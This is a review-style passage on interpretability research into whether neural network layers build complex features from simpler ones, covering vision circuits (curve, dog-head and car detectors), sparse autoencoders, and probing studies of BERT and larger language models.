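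The rotated layer contains everything the original did, but Network Dissection finds far fewer concepts in it. A low count can therefore mean either that the concepts are absent or that the layer spreads them over many units. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. The main rotation test covered only the fifth layer. If training aligns concepts with single units less closely in lower layers, the counts exaggerate the difference between the layers.

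### Labels joined by AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit one label, even if the unit responds to several things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead search for a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They start with the best single concepts, extend each with another concept by AND, OR or AND NOT, keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeat. (Others have since adapted such scores to graph networks.)

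Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable because the formulas include single labels as a special case, but they also corrected some mistakes. For example, Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

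They also inspected 128 random units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones. The meaningful group includes a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Here a person could supply the missing concept by looking at the formula, which partly answers Räz's objection.

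The word "compositional" describes the label, not how the network computes the unit's activation. A formula with OR may describe a unit that responds to several kinds of object without building any of them from parts. AND applies to each pixel separately, so "wheel AND window" would require pixels that are both wheel and window. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for later work, so their formulas cannot express the arrangement of parts that the stricter kind of composition requires. They also tested only one layer of the image network, so their results do not show whether formulas grow more complex with depth.

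The formula is also not always the best one available. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions. When concepts overlapped, as "cat" and "black" do, 10–40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best.

A good match to a label does not show that the unit helps the network, either. In the scene classifier, accuracy was higher on images that activated the more explainable units (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another (a correlation of −0.60). Its most explainable units often responded to crude cues, such as the word "man" appearing in only one of the two sentences.

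### From huskies to mammals

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) looks for a different kind of higher concept. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words in which a husky is a kind of dog, a dog a kind of mammal, and a mammal a kind of animal. ImageNet's training labels name specific classes such as "husky", so a network that learns to recognise mammals in general does so without "mammal" as a training label.

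For each concept, Wang and colleagues use gradients to find the positions in a layer's map that matter most for it. They then train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations at these positions from those for other concepts and the background, and estimate how much each unit contributes to the classifier, alone and in combination with others. They score the classifier by F1, which is high only if it finds most of the concept's positions and rarely mislabels other positions as the concept. In VGG-19, the F1 score for "mammal" was 0.04 in the fifth convolutional layer and about 0.8 in the fourteenth.

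This is strong evidence that general categories become easier to read from the later layers. But dogs and cats are kinds of mammals, not parts of them as wheels and windows are parts of a car, so the result is more about how closely the layers match named categories than about how concepts are composed. Single units can also match concepts only loosely. One unit contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to the wheels of cars.

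The larger receptive fields of higher layers offer a simpler explanation for part of the improvement. By the formula of Araujo and colleagues, each position covers 24 by 24 pixels of the image in VGG-19's fifth convolutional layer and 188 by 188 in its fourteenth. Few people could recognise a mammal from a patch of fur 24 pixels wide. AlexNet's lower layers are also limited by small receptive fields.

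### Vision transformers

Vision transformers remove this restriction. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, attention can update each patch's numbers using information from all the other patches, so even a first-layer unit can depend on the whole image. If simple features still come first in these networks, small receptive fields can't be the reason.

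In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and others found that vision transformers use information from the whole image in earlier layers than convolutional networks do. The layers of a vision transformer also resemble one another more, partly because residual connections carry features forward. These findings concern the similarity of whole layers, which doesn't show which concepts a layer contains.

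Network Dissection does not transfer easily to such models. It needs images with labelled regions, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that both it and the logical formulas mainly suit convolutional units. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues instead used CLIP, a model that measures how well a word fits an image. They collected the images that most activated each unit and chose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000 common English words. They did this for all 12 layers of four vision transformers, which differed only in their training, and for a ResNet-50.

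Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four transformers and were almost absent from the last. In one model, 19 first-layer units had the label "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled from the early layers to the late ones. ResNet-50 showed a very similar trend, with somewhat more texture units in its middle layers.

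Dorszewski and colleagues discarded every label that scored below the average for its layer, which left 300 to 350 of the 768 units in a typical layer. This makes the categories easier to compare, but hides any difference in how many units are interpretable at each depth. Low-level labels are also still missing, because English has common words like "green" and "violin" but none for an edge at 30 degrees.

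*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers to separate features that share units through superposition. People then described about 6,600 of the resulting features in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts. Colours and lines again dominated the early layers, while object parts and whole objects became more common later. The second layer of one model contained curve detectors, each for a different angle. Free descriptions therefore identified edges and curves in early layers, which Broden has no labels for.

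One feature in the earliest layer responded to an L-shaped corner within a single patch, but not to the same corner split across patches. So the model started with local patterns even though attention gave it access to neighbouring patches. Several layers later, another feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need the non-linear steps of several layers, however much of the image each layer can use.

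People found features easier to interpret in the early and late layers than in the middle, where some responded to things such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Features therefore do not get steadily closer to concepts that people can name as depth increases. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on six layers of a larger, 24-layer CLIP model and found colours and simple textures in the earliest of them, then objects, and finally whole scenes.

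The evidence from linear probes is more mixed. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used them to test each layer of a 12-layer transformer for whether an image patch contains a boundary and how far its contents are from the camera. Sanghavi reports that boundaries are easiest to read at layers 5–6 and distance at layer 8, and takes this as evidence of a hierarchy. But the average error for distance is the same at layers 5 and 8, about 0.88 metres, so the peaks are weak evidence that the network represents boundaries before distance.

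By layer 3, the boundary probe had made 96% of its total improvement and the distance probe only 20%. By layer 4, the distance probe had reached 95%, so distance lags behind boundaries by only about one layer. Both boundaries and distance became harder to read in the last layer, so that layer does not simply add new features to the old ones.

Concepts emerge at different depths in other models. In the 24-layer version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) finds that surface angle is easiest to read at layer 18, distance at layer 21 and the category of each region at layer 24. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), the effect of belonging to the same class is largest at mid-depth in DINOv2 but early in its successor, DINOv3. That result would fit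 poorly with the idea that categories must come last, but it rests on only four layers per model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

Features can also change layers during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small vision transformer at many points in its training, and matched features that responded to the same images. The features that moved mostly shifted towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. The share of features specific to one class rose from 8% after the first epoch to 33% after the last, but these features were no more or less likely to move than others. A feature's layer therefore depends partly on the stage of training, and is not a fixed measure of its complexity.

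Järve and colleagues also found that the deeper layers settled first. This is the reverse of what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their convolutional network, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that upper features can form only once the lower ones are stable. The difference may arise because Järve and colleagues studied only the model's summary token, an extra position that starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention. Edge and texture features in the patches could have settled much earlier without appearing in their results.

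## Tracing how a feature is built from earlier ones

A network may have wheel detectors in its fourth layer and car detectors in its fifth without building one from the other. The car detectors could get most of their input from units that respond to asphalt and shiny paint, while the wheel detectors mainly feed a bicycle detector.

The weights can show which earlier units a car detector draws on. The input to its ReLU is a constant plus a contribution from each earlier unit, which is that unit's activation times its weight. If the wheel unit's activation is 5 and its weight to the car unit is 0.8, wheels contribute 4. A unit with a weight of 2 contributes nothing when it is inactive. A 5-by-5 filter also has a separate weight for each position, which shows where in the patch the wheel has to be. This matters for the stricter kind of composition, which depends on how the parts are arranged.

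Researchers can also intervene by silencing the wheel unit and checking whether the car unit's activation falls more than when they silence another, equally active unit. Both methods help only if we know what the two units detect, so much of the work on tracing goes into finding that out.

### Curves from lines

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced connections of this kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. Their most thorough example is a family of ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. Each detector responds to curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels.

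Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments, four of which concern what the units detect. Activation maximisation reliably produces curves. The ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate a unit contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves activate it too, but straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the unit's activation fell and the detector for the next angle became more active.

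*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of the ten units more closely. Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. When the unit was strongly active, the patch nearly always contained a suitable curve, but most of its activations were weak, and many of those came from patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. Tracing the activation back showed that some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Drawings gave a clearer result, with the best ones raising the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

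The other three arguments concern the wiring. Olah and colleagues inspected the weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. They displayed these weights as a 5-by-5 grid, which merges two steps of the network into one and ignores a ReLU between them. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. The weights from earlier detectors of the opposite orientation are negative all along the curve. In the next layer, the units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and rounded surfaces, as one would expect.

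*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) provides the last argument, a hand-built replacement for InceptionV1's curve detectors. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network. The design follows the chain the researchers had found in InceptionV1: edge filters feed crude line detectors, which feed line and early curve detectors, which feed the full curve detectors. The result has around 50,000 weights and responds to drawn curves of many sizes and angles much as the original does. Building it by hand was feasible because the detectors for different angles have roughly the same wiring, rotated.

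The replacement shows that lines in the right arrangement are enough to make a curve detector, but not that InceptionV1 uses only lines. Shah notes that the handmade version, unlike the original, does not handle varied colours and textures, and Olah and colleagues mention many small weights whose role they do not understand. Some of those weights may help the original handle this variation.

*Curve Detectors* also follows curves through four consecutive layers. The earliest curve units respond to small curves and, weakly, to curves that face the opposite way. The larger curve detectors in the next layer also have this flaw, but it is gone by mixed3b. One layer later, units start to detect objects. For example, a unit that seemed to respond to curves at three different angles was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Much of the change across these layers is the gradual refinement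 of one feature, which the usual account of edges, then parts, then objects leaves out.

### Dog heads and cars

Over a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and many units in InceptionV1 respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these units through four layers. In the first three, the network has separate, mirrored sets of units for heads that face left and heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Units in the last of the four layers have positive weights from both sets and respond to a head facing either way.

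The network therefore builds this invariance to direction by composition, detecting two specific arrangements and joining them. It could have done this more simply by adding up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appear. Units for a head with a neck are just as specific about position, since their weights favour a head only on the correct side of the neck. But Olah and colleagues also mention more direct routes, in which parts of the head reach the later units without passing through the left and right sets.

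Olah tested part of this circuit by removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), he reported that the network then misclassified animals facing right. The slides don't quantify the effect, and the test measured the network's final answer, not the response of the units that join the two directions.

The car detector, a unit in layer mixed4c, comes closest to the textbook example. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) note that the three units in the previous layer with the largest weights to it respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. According to Olah and colleagues, the weights favour windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. The unit should therefore respond less to a heap of car parts than to a car, which is composition in the strict sense because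 the arrangement of the parts matters. Olah and colleagues do not report testing this with an image that has the wheels above the windows.

### Where the car feature goes next

The network spreads the car feature over several units in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. This is surprising because one would expect that layer to use this car detector for something more complex, or at least to pass it on. Olah and colleagues take this as an example of superposition.

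A later layer could still recover the car. Suppose each of four units detects a different breed of dog, activating at 1 for its own breed, and a car activates all four at 0.5. A later unit that computes max(0, sum − 1) outputs 0 for a single dog and 1 for a car. It would also output 1 for a photograph of two different breeds, so the scheme works only if such photographs are rare or other units correct the mistake.

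This makes the layered account harder to test. A researcher who labels the four units "dog" and finds strong weights from them to a class such as "taxi" would conclude that the network builds its concept of a taxi from dog features. Silencing one of the units would not separate the two features either, because it would weaken both. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

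InceptionV1 has a pure car unit in one layer but mixes the car feature with other features in a later layer, so a unit's purity doesn't simply increase with depth. Network Dissection might find no car detector in the later layer.

### Breaking the connections

Olah and colleagues picked out the car's parts by the size of their weights. Rajaram and colleagues tested whether this is a good way to find circuits in general. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on artificial images, each showing two small photographs on a plain background. The images fell into 20 classes, such as "tabby and pajama" or "sports car and loafer", so the network had to recognise ten kinds of object and identify which pair each image contained.

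To find the units for "tabby", the researchers scored each pair of units in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by the gradient, which measures how much the later unit would change if the earlier one changed slightly. They kept the units with the highest total scores. Then they set the chosen units in one layer to zero and kept the other units in the next layer at their normal activations, so that the change affected only the chosen units there. This cuts the connections between chosen units and leaves other routes intact.

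Cutting these circuits greatly reduced accuracy on the classes that contained the object and slightly raised it on the others. When Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any class that contained a loafer. Cutting random circuits had a negligible effect. So did cutting circuits chosen by the size of their weights; a large weight changes little when the unit it comes from is rarely active.

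This does not overturn the original car circuit, because on ordinary photographs of cars the new method recovered all the units that Olah and colleagues had found, plus more car units. But it does mean that anyone who reads weights also has to check how active the earlier unit is.

The circuits for a pair such as "tabby and pajama" also consisted largely of the units in the separate tabby and pajama circuits. This is good evidence that the network combines earlier features, but this training task required it to. The classes also depend only on which two objects are present, not on how they are arranged.

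### Linking clusters instead of units

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) avoids the problem of mixed units by working with patterns of activation across a whole layer. The method starts with 50 photographs of one class, such as tow trucks.

1. In the highest layer chosen, divide each photograph into regions with similar activations. At each lower layer, divide these regions further.
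2. Run each region through the network on its own, with the rest of the photograph blank, and sort the resulting activations into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
3. For a concept in a lower layer, train a linear classifier to separate its activations from those of random images. This gives the concept's direction in that layer.
4. For each region that belongs to a higher concept, use gradients to check whether a small step in the lower concept's direction would bring the higher layer's activations closer to the higher concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which it would.

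If the step helps in 40 regions out of 50, the link has a strength of 0.8. A step in a meaningless direction would help in about half of them, so Kowal and colleagues discard links whose strength does not differ significantly from 0.5. Strength measures how often the step helps, not how much, so even a link with a strength of 1 could reflect a tiny effect.

In VGG16, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt were both linked to a later cluster of wheels on a road. In earlier layers, brown patches and striped patterns were linked to brown and green stripes. The class "tow truck" depended strongly on both the truck and its surroundings. This resembles the textbook hierarchy, except that some parts belong to the background.

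Kowal and colleagues checked their concepts by suppressing one at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, so the network depends on the concepts. They tested the links less directly, by giving the network only the regions that matched each concept. Concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to produce higher scores for that class.

They then compared five networks: the convolutional networks ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetv3, and the transformers MViT and ViT-b. The supplement to the paper gives these averages for ResNet50:

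| Stage of ResNet50 | Concepts per class | Average strength of links to the next stage or the class | Region size, as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.55 | 12% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 48% |

In all five networks, the last layers had fewer concepts than the early ones, with about two per class at the end, typically the object and its background. The number of links per concept fell with depth in the convolutional networks, but stayed about the same in the transformers until the final layer. The last links also varied more in strength in the transformers, which Kowal and colleagues interpret as a sign that these networks combine earlier concepts more selectively.

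Across all the layers analysed, the strength of the links followed no common pattern among the models. Strength declined in the later layers of VGG16, dropped sharply just before the end of MobileNetv3 and held steady in MViT. In ResNet50 and ViT-b it was steady until it rose at the last layer.

Some of the pyramid shape comes from the method. Because each lower region is a piece of a higher one, regions must get smaller closer to the input in any network, and more pieces can form more clusters. The links are better evidence of composition than the number or size of the concepts. They show that a lower concept pushes the activations towards a higher one, but they are measured with a small step along a gradient, which does not show what would happen if the lower concept were absent.

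Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, silence a single unit, record which units in the next layer become less active, and repeat the process with those units. They applied this method to four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For a photograph of a peacock, one ResNet50 circuit led from units responding to blue tones to units responding to blue scales, and then to units responding to blue patterns on decorative objects.

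But Kwon and colleagues keep a connection only if the same images strongly activate both units, because they regard the others as spurious. This rule favours refinements of one concept over combinations of different ones. For example, if a wheel unit responds most to bicycles and a car unit to cars, the method could drop their connection even when silencing the wheel unit weakens the car unit. The method also ignores cases where silencing a unit makes a later one more active, so it would miss the inhibition between units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

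### Missing curves and continuous ones

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b don't cover orientations evenly. *Curve Detectors* had noted two large gaps and attributed them partly to other units that respond to curves at two very different angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and found more curve features, which fill several of the gaps but don't correspond to any single unit.

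Gorton also split up one of the units that respond to two angles. The autoencoder replaced it with a feature for each angle and a third feature that still responded to both. As Gorton increased the pressure to use few features, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, so the third was probably a flaw of the autoencoder, not a real feature of the network. The paper presents a set of examples and does not trace what the new curve features are built from. It does show that earlier descriptions of the best-studied circuit in an image network left out some of its parts.

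In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether a list of separate curve detectors is the right description. Their method gives each feature a small block of directions instead of one, so a feature can be present or absent and also take a position within its block. In InceptionV1, they found that the curve detectors all read from a single continuous curve feature.

Two numbers, x = cos θ and y = sin θ, can represent a curve at angle θ. A unit that computes max(0, x cos φ + y sin φ) then responds most to curves at angle φ, and any number of such units, each with a different φ, can use the same pair. The number of curve detectors would then be arbitrary, since the angle varies continuously. This idea fits well with the rotated copies of the same wiring that Cammarata and colleagues found, and it leaves their account of how lines form curves largely intact, but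 it changes what counts as one feature in the circuit.

### Features with an input and an output side

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not the step that produced them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore uses transcoders, as do many attribution graphs for language models. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict the output of one processing step from its input. Each of its features has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another for what it adds to the output, so researchers can estimate how much one feature contributes to a later one. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders trained on an image generator were as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate.

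In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how the image models CLIP and DINO recognise an abstract concept like "angry", which has no appearance of its own. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and had a language model list the concrete things visible in each icon. For a given icon, they traced the features that contributed to the abstract concept back to the input, and named each feature after the visible things it correlated with.

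Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, followed by features for objects, such as fire or a face, and then for the abstract concept. Interventions on the circuits confirmed that the intermediate features contribute to the result. When the icon contained the written word, the models reached the concept through features for text instead.

This composition is looser than in the car circuit, because fire is a sign of anger rather than a part of it. The model has presumably learned that the two go together. The method keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot reveal a feature that works by ruling something out. Still, unlike the layer-by-layer counts for vision transformers, it follows chains of features through a transformer and tests them by intervention.

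### How much of a network the examples cover

In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. For far fewer units, they also traced the connections that determine what a unit responds to. Studying the ten curve detectors alone took months, although the team had expected it to take a week.

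The examples are also not a random sample. Olah and colleagues chose the dog circuit because they found it particularly interesting, and curve detectors are unusually easy to study because they are close to the input and can easily be tested with drawings. Units that respond to unrelated things are much harder to trace. If the network computes those units in a messier way, the published circuits make the network look tidier than it is.

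Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, which gives some reason to expect similar circuits in other networks. However, they call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns only the features, not the weights between them. Olah also mentioned that networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features of this kind.

Sparse dictionaries have not yet shown how common the textbook kind of composition is. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on the same network, found examples of features spread across layers but left an overview of the whole network to future work. The automatic methods cover more concepts, and Kowal and colleagues chose their 50 classes at random, but these methods measure only how strongly concepts are linked. To learn how common textbook composition is, someone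 would have to draw higher-layer units or features at random, silence the supposed parts of each one, rearrange those parts in the image, and count how often the response falls.

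## Layers of language models

Unlike pixels, the smallest units of text already have meanings. If a sentence contains the word "wheel", a language model can have a wheel feature in its first layer without building it from simpler features. So for text, how closely a layer's features match named concepts is a poor guide to how much the layer has computed.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Its input does not include letters, the smallest parts of a word for a human reader. A composite feature depends on several tokens together, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb, what "hot dog" means, or which person a pronoun refers to. Some also draw on knowledge from training, such as the fact that Dallas is in Texas, or concern the writer's intention, as with sarcasm.

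### How a transformer layer combines tokens

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector. At layer 0, before any processing, the vector contains no information about the surrounding words. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the steps of a typical layer as follows:

a = Attention(Norm(h)), ĥ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(ĥ)), h′ = ĥ + m

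Here h is the vector entering the layer, h′ is the vector leaving it, and Norm rescales the numbers in a vector. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of ordinary units that processes each position separately. In "hot dog", attention can bring information about "hot" to the position of "dog", where MLP units can respond to the combination.

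Both additions are residual connections, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

### The order of grammatical tasks in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually labelled parts of speech first, then analysed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same order in the layers of BERT, an early transformer trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides.

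Their method, edge probing, puts eight tasks into one format. A classifier receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For coreference, it might receive the vectors for "Mary" and "she" and predict whether they refer to the same person. The classifier does not receive the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context has to come from BERT's vectors. BERT's weights stay fixed.

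The classifier works on a weighted average of the vectors from all layers, and learns these weights along with its own. If s⁽ˡ⁾ is the weight on layer l and the weights add up to 1, the task's centre of gravity is

E = Σ l · s⁽ˡ⁾

A task with weights of 0.5 on layer 4, 0.3 on layer 6 and 0.2 on layer 10 has a centre of gravity of 2 + 1.8 + 2 = 5.8.

As a second measure, Tenney and his co-authors trained a series of classifiers, starting with layer 0 alone and adding one layer each time. If Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the improvement from adding layer l, the expected layer is Σ l · Δ⁽ˡ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ˡ⁾, summed from layer 1 upwards. This is roughly the average layer at which the classifier first gets an example right, excluding examples that need no context.

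In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first on both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

These averages cover a wide spread of layers. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a classifier can guess from shallow statistics. For two of the tasks about meaning, the weights were nearly equal across all layers. A task with equal weights on layers 0 to 24 has a centre of gravity of 12, as does a task that relies only on layer 12, so the centre of gravity alone can't show that a task has a typical layer.

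Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the team, only after they could identify its role as the side that lost. The role, a higher-level feature, seems to have helped settle the entity type, a lower-level one.

### Distance between words

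Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated seven of the tasks with the 12-layer BERT and sorted the examples by context length, the distance in tokens that a prediction has to cover. For four of the tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

Within every range of context lengths, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when all the grammatical links covered nine tokens or more and the entities only three to five, the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths, Slobodkin and his colleagues could get 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. That is only 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the kind of task also matters, but some of BERT's apparent hierarchy comes from the distance between words. This resembles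 the receptive-field problem in image networks, even though BERT's attention can reach every token within one layer.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* that the order also roughly held for Dutch, in one Dutch and one multilingual model. But even within part-of-speech labelling, the best layer varied by type of word. Labels for words like determiners and pronouns stopped improving around layer 6 of 12 and stayed readable after that. Verbs reached their best scores in later layers than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

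### When the probe does the work

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word can learn to label it a noun without using context. In Tenney's data, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had combined information from different words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They created a control task by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help here, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

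They tested this on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT:

| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more flexible probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost anything. Edge probing uses this more flexible type of probe, so the same doubt applies to its scores.

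Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. For parts of speech, layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may be more accurate only because the word itself is easier to identify from that layer. This could affect any claim that simple grammar belongs to the lowest layers, since those layers also preserve the words best.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because a low score can reflect the layer as much as the probe. If a layer makes words easy to identify, it also makes random tags for those words easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. The paper tested a probe that reached 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests pointed to the opposite.

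Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a standard check. Researchers also adapt them to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

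These results don't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property from one layer of BERT and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. When no words were hidden from the model, parts of speech were easy to read from every layer, but removing them hurt its predictions most at layer 11 of 12, while the pipeline would suggest a layer near the bottom. Named entities also mattered most in the last layers, which fits the pipeline better.

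### Easy and hard concepts in larger models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's base form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In English, linear probes identified the base form with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers and less accurately with depth, while they identified inflection with at least 90% accuracy in nearly all layers.

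Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for base forms. Li and Subramani interpret the near-zero selectivity as a sign that the probes rely on surface correlations, but we would expect it even if the early layers represented words perfectly, because finding the base form is almost a lookup from the word, much like the control task. There are also far more base forms than inflections, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

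The best-known claim about more abstract concepts is that harder ones become readable in deeper layers. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring Concept Depth*, using linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families. They used nine datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips. To measure difficulty separately, they asked three models the questions directly.

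| Dataset | Average accuracy when asked directly | Where probes succeed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 94% | accuracy jumps in intermediate layers |
| Cities (facts about cities) | 92% | accuracy jumps in intermediate layers |
| STSA (sentiment) | 91% | accuracy jumps in intermediate layers |
| HateEval (hate speech) | 76% | already stable in shallow layers |
| Counterfact (other facts) | 71% | deeper layers, with low accuracy |
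| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 70% | peak in middle layers, with low accuracy |
| Sarcasm | 66% | accuracy jumps in intermediate layers |
| CommonClaim (general claims) | 65% | already stable in shallow layers |
| Coinflip | 59% | peak in middle layers |

Jin and colleagues report a significant correlation between the two measures, but there are clear exceptions. The two datasets for which probe accuracy settled in the shallowest layers were among the harder ones when the models answered directly, and the three easiest datasets needed intermediate layers. Jin and colleagues also sorted the datasets into easy and complex partly by the depth at which probes succeeded, so the claim that complex concepts need more depth is partly circular.

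Some of the improvement with depth may be unrelated to complexity. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probed Llama 3 8B for four concepts, using only the vector of the last token. At layer 0, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and in later layers it was well above that. But a probe on the average of all the layer-0 vectors reached 87%. The words alone were enough to detect the concepts most of the time, and the early layers may mainly have moved that information to the last position.

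In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a question's wording also reveals much about the level of thinking it requires. The study sorted questions into six levels, from recalling facts upwards. Linear probes predicted the level from the earliest layers with accuracy well above the 17% expected from guessing, and accuracy rose with depth before it plateaued.

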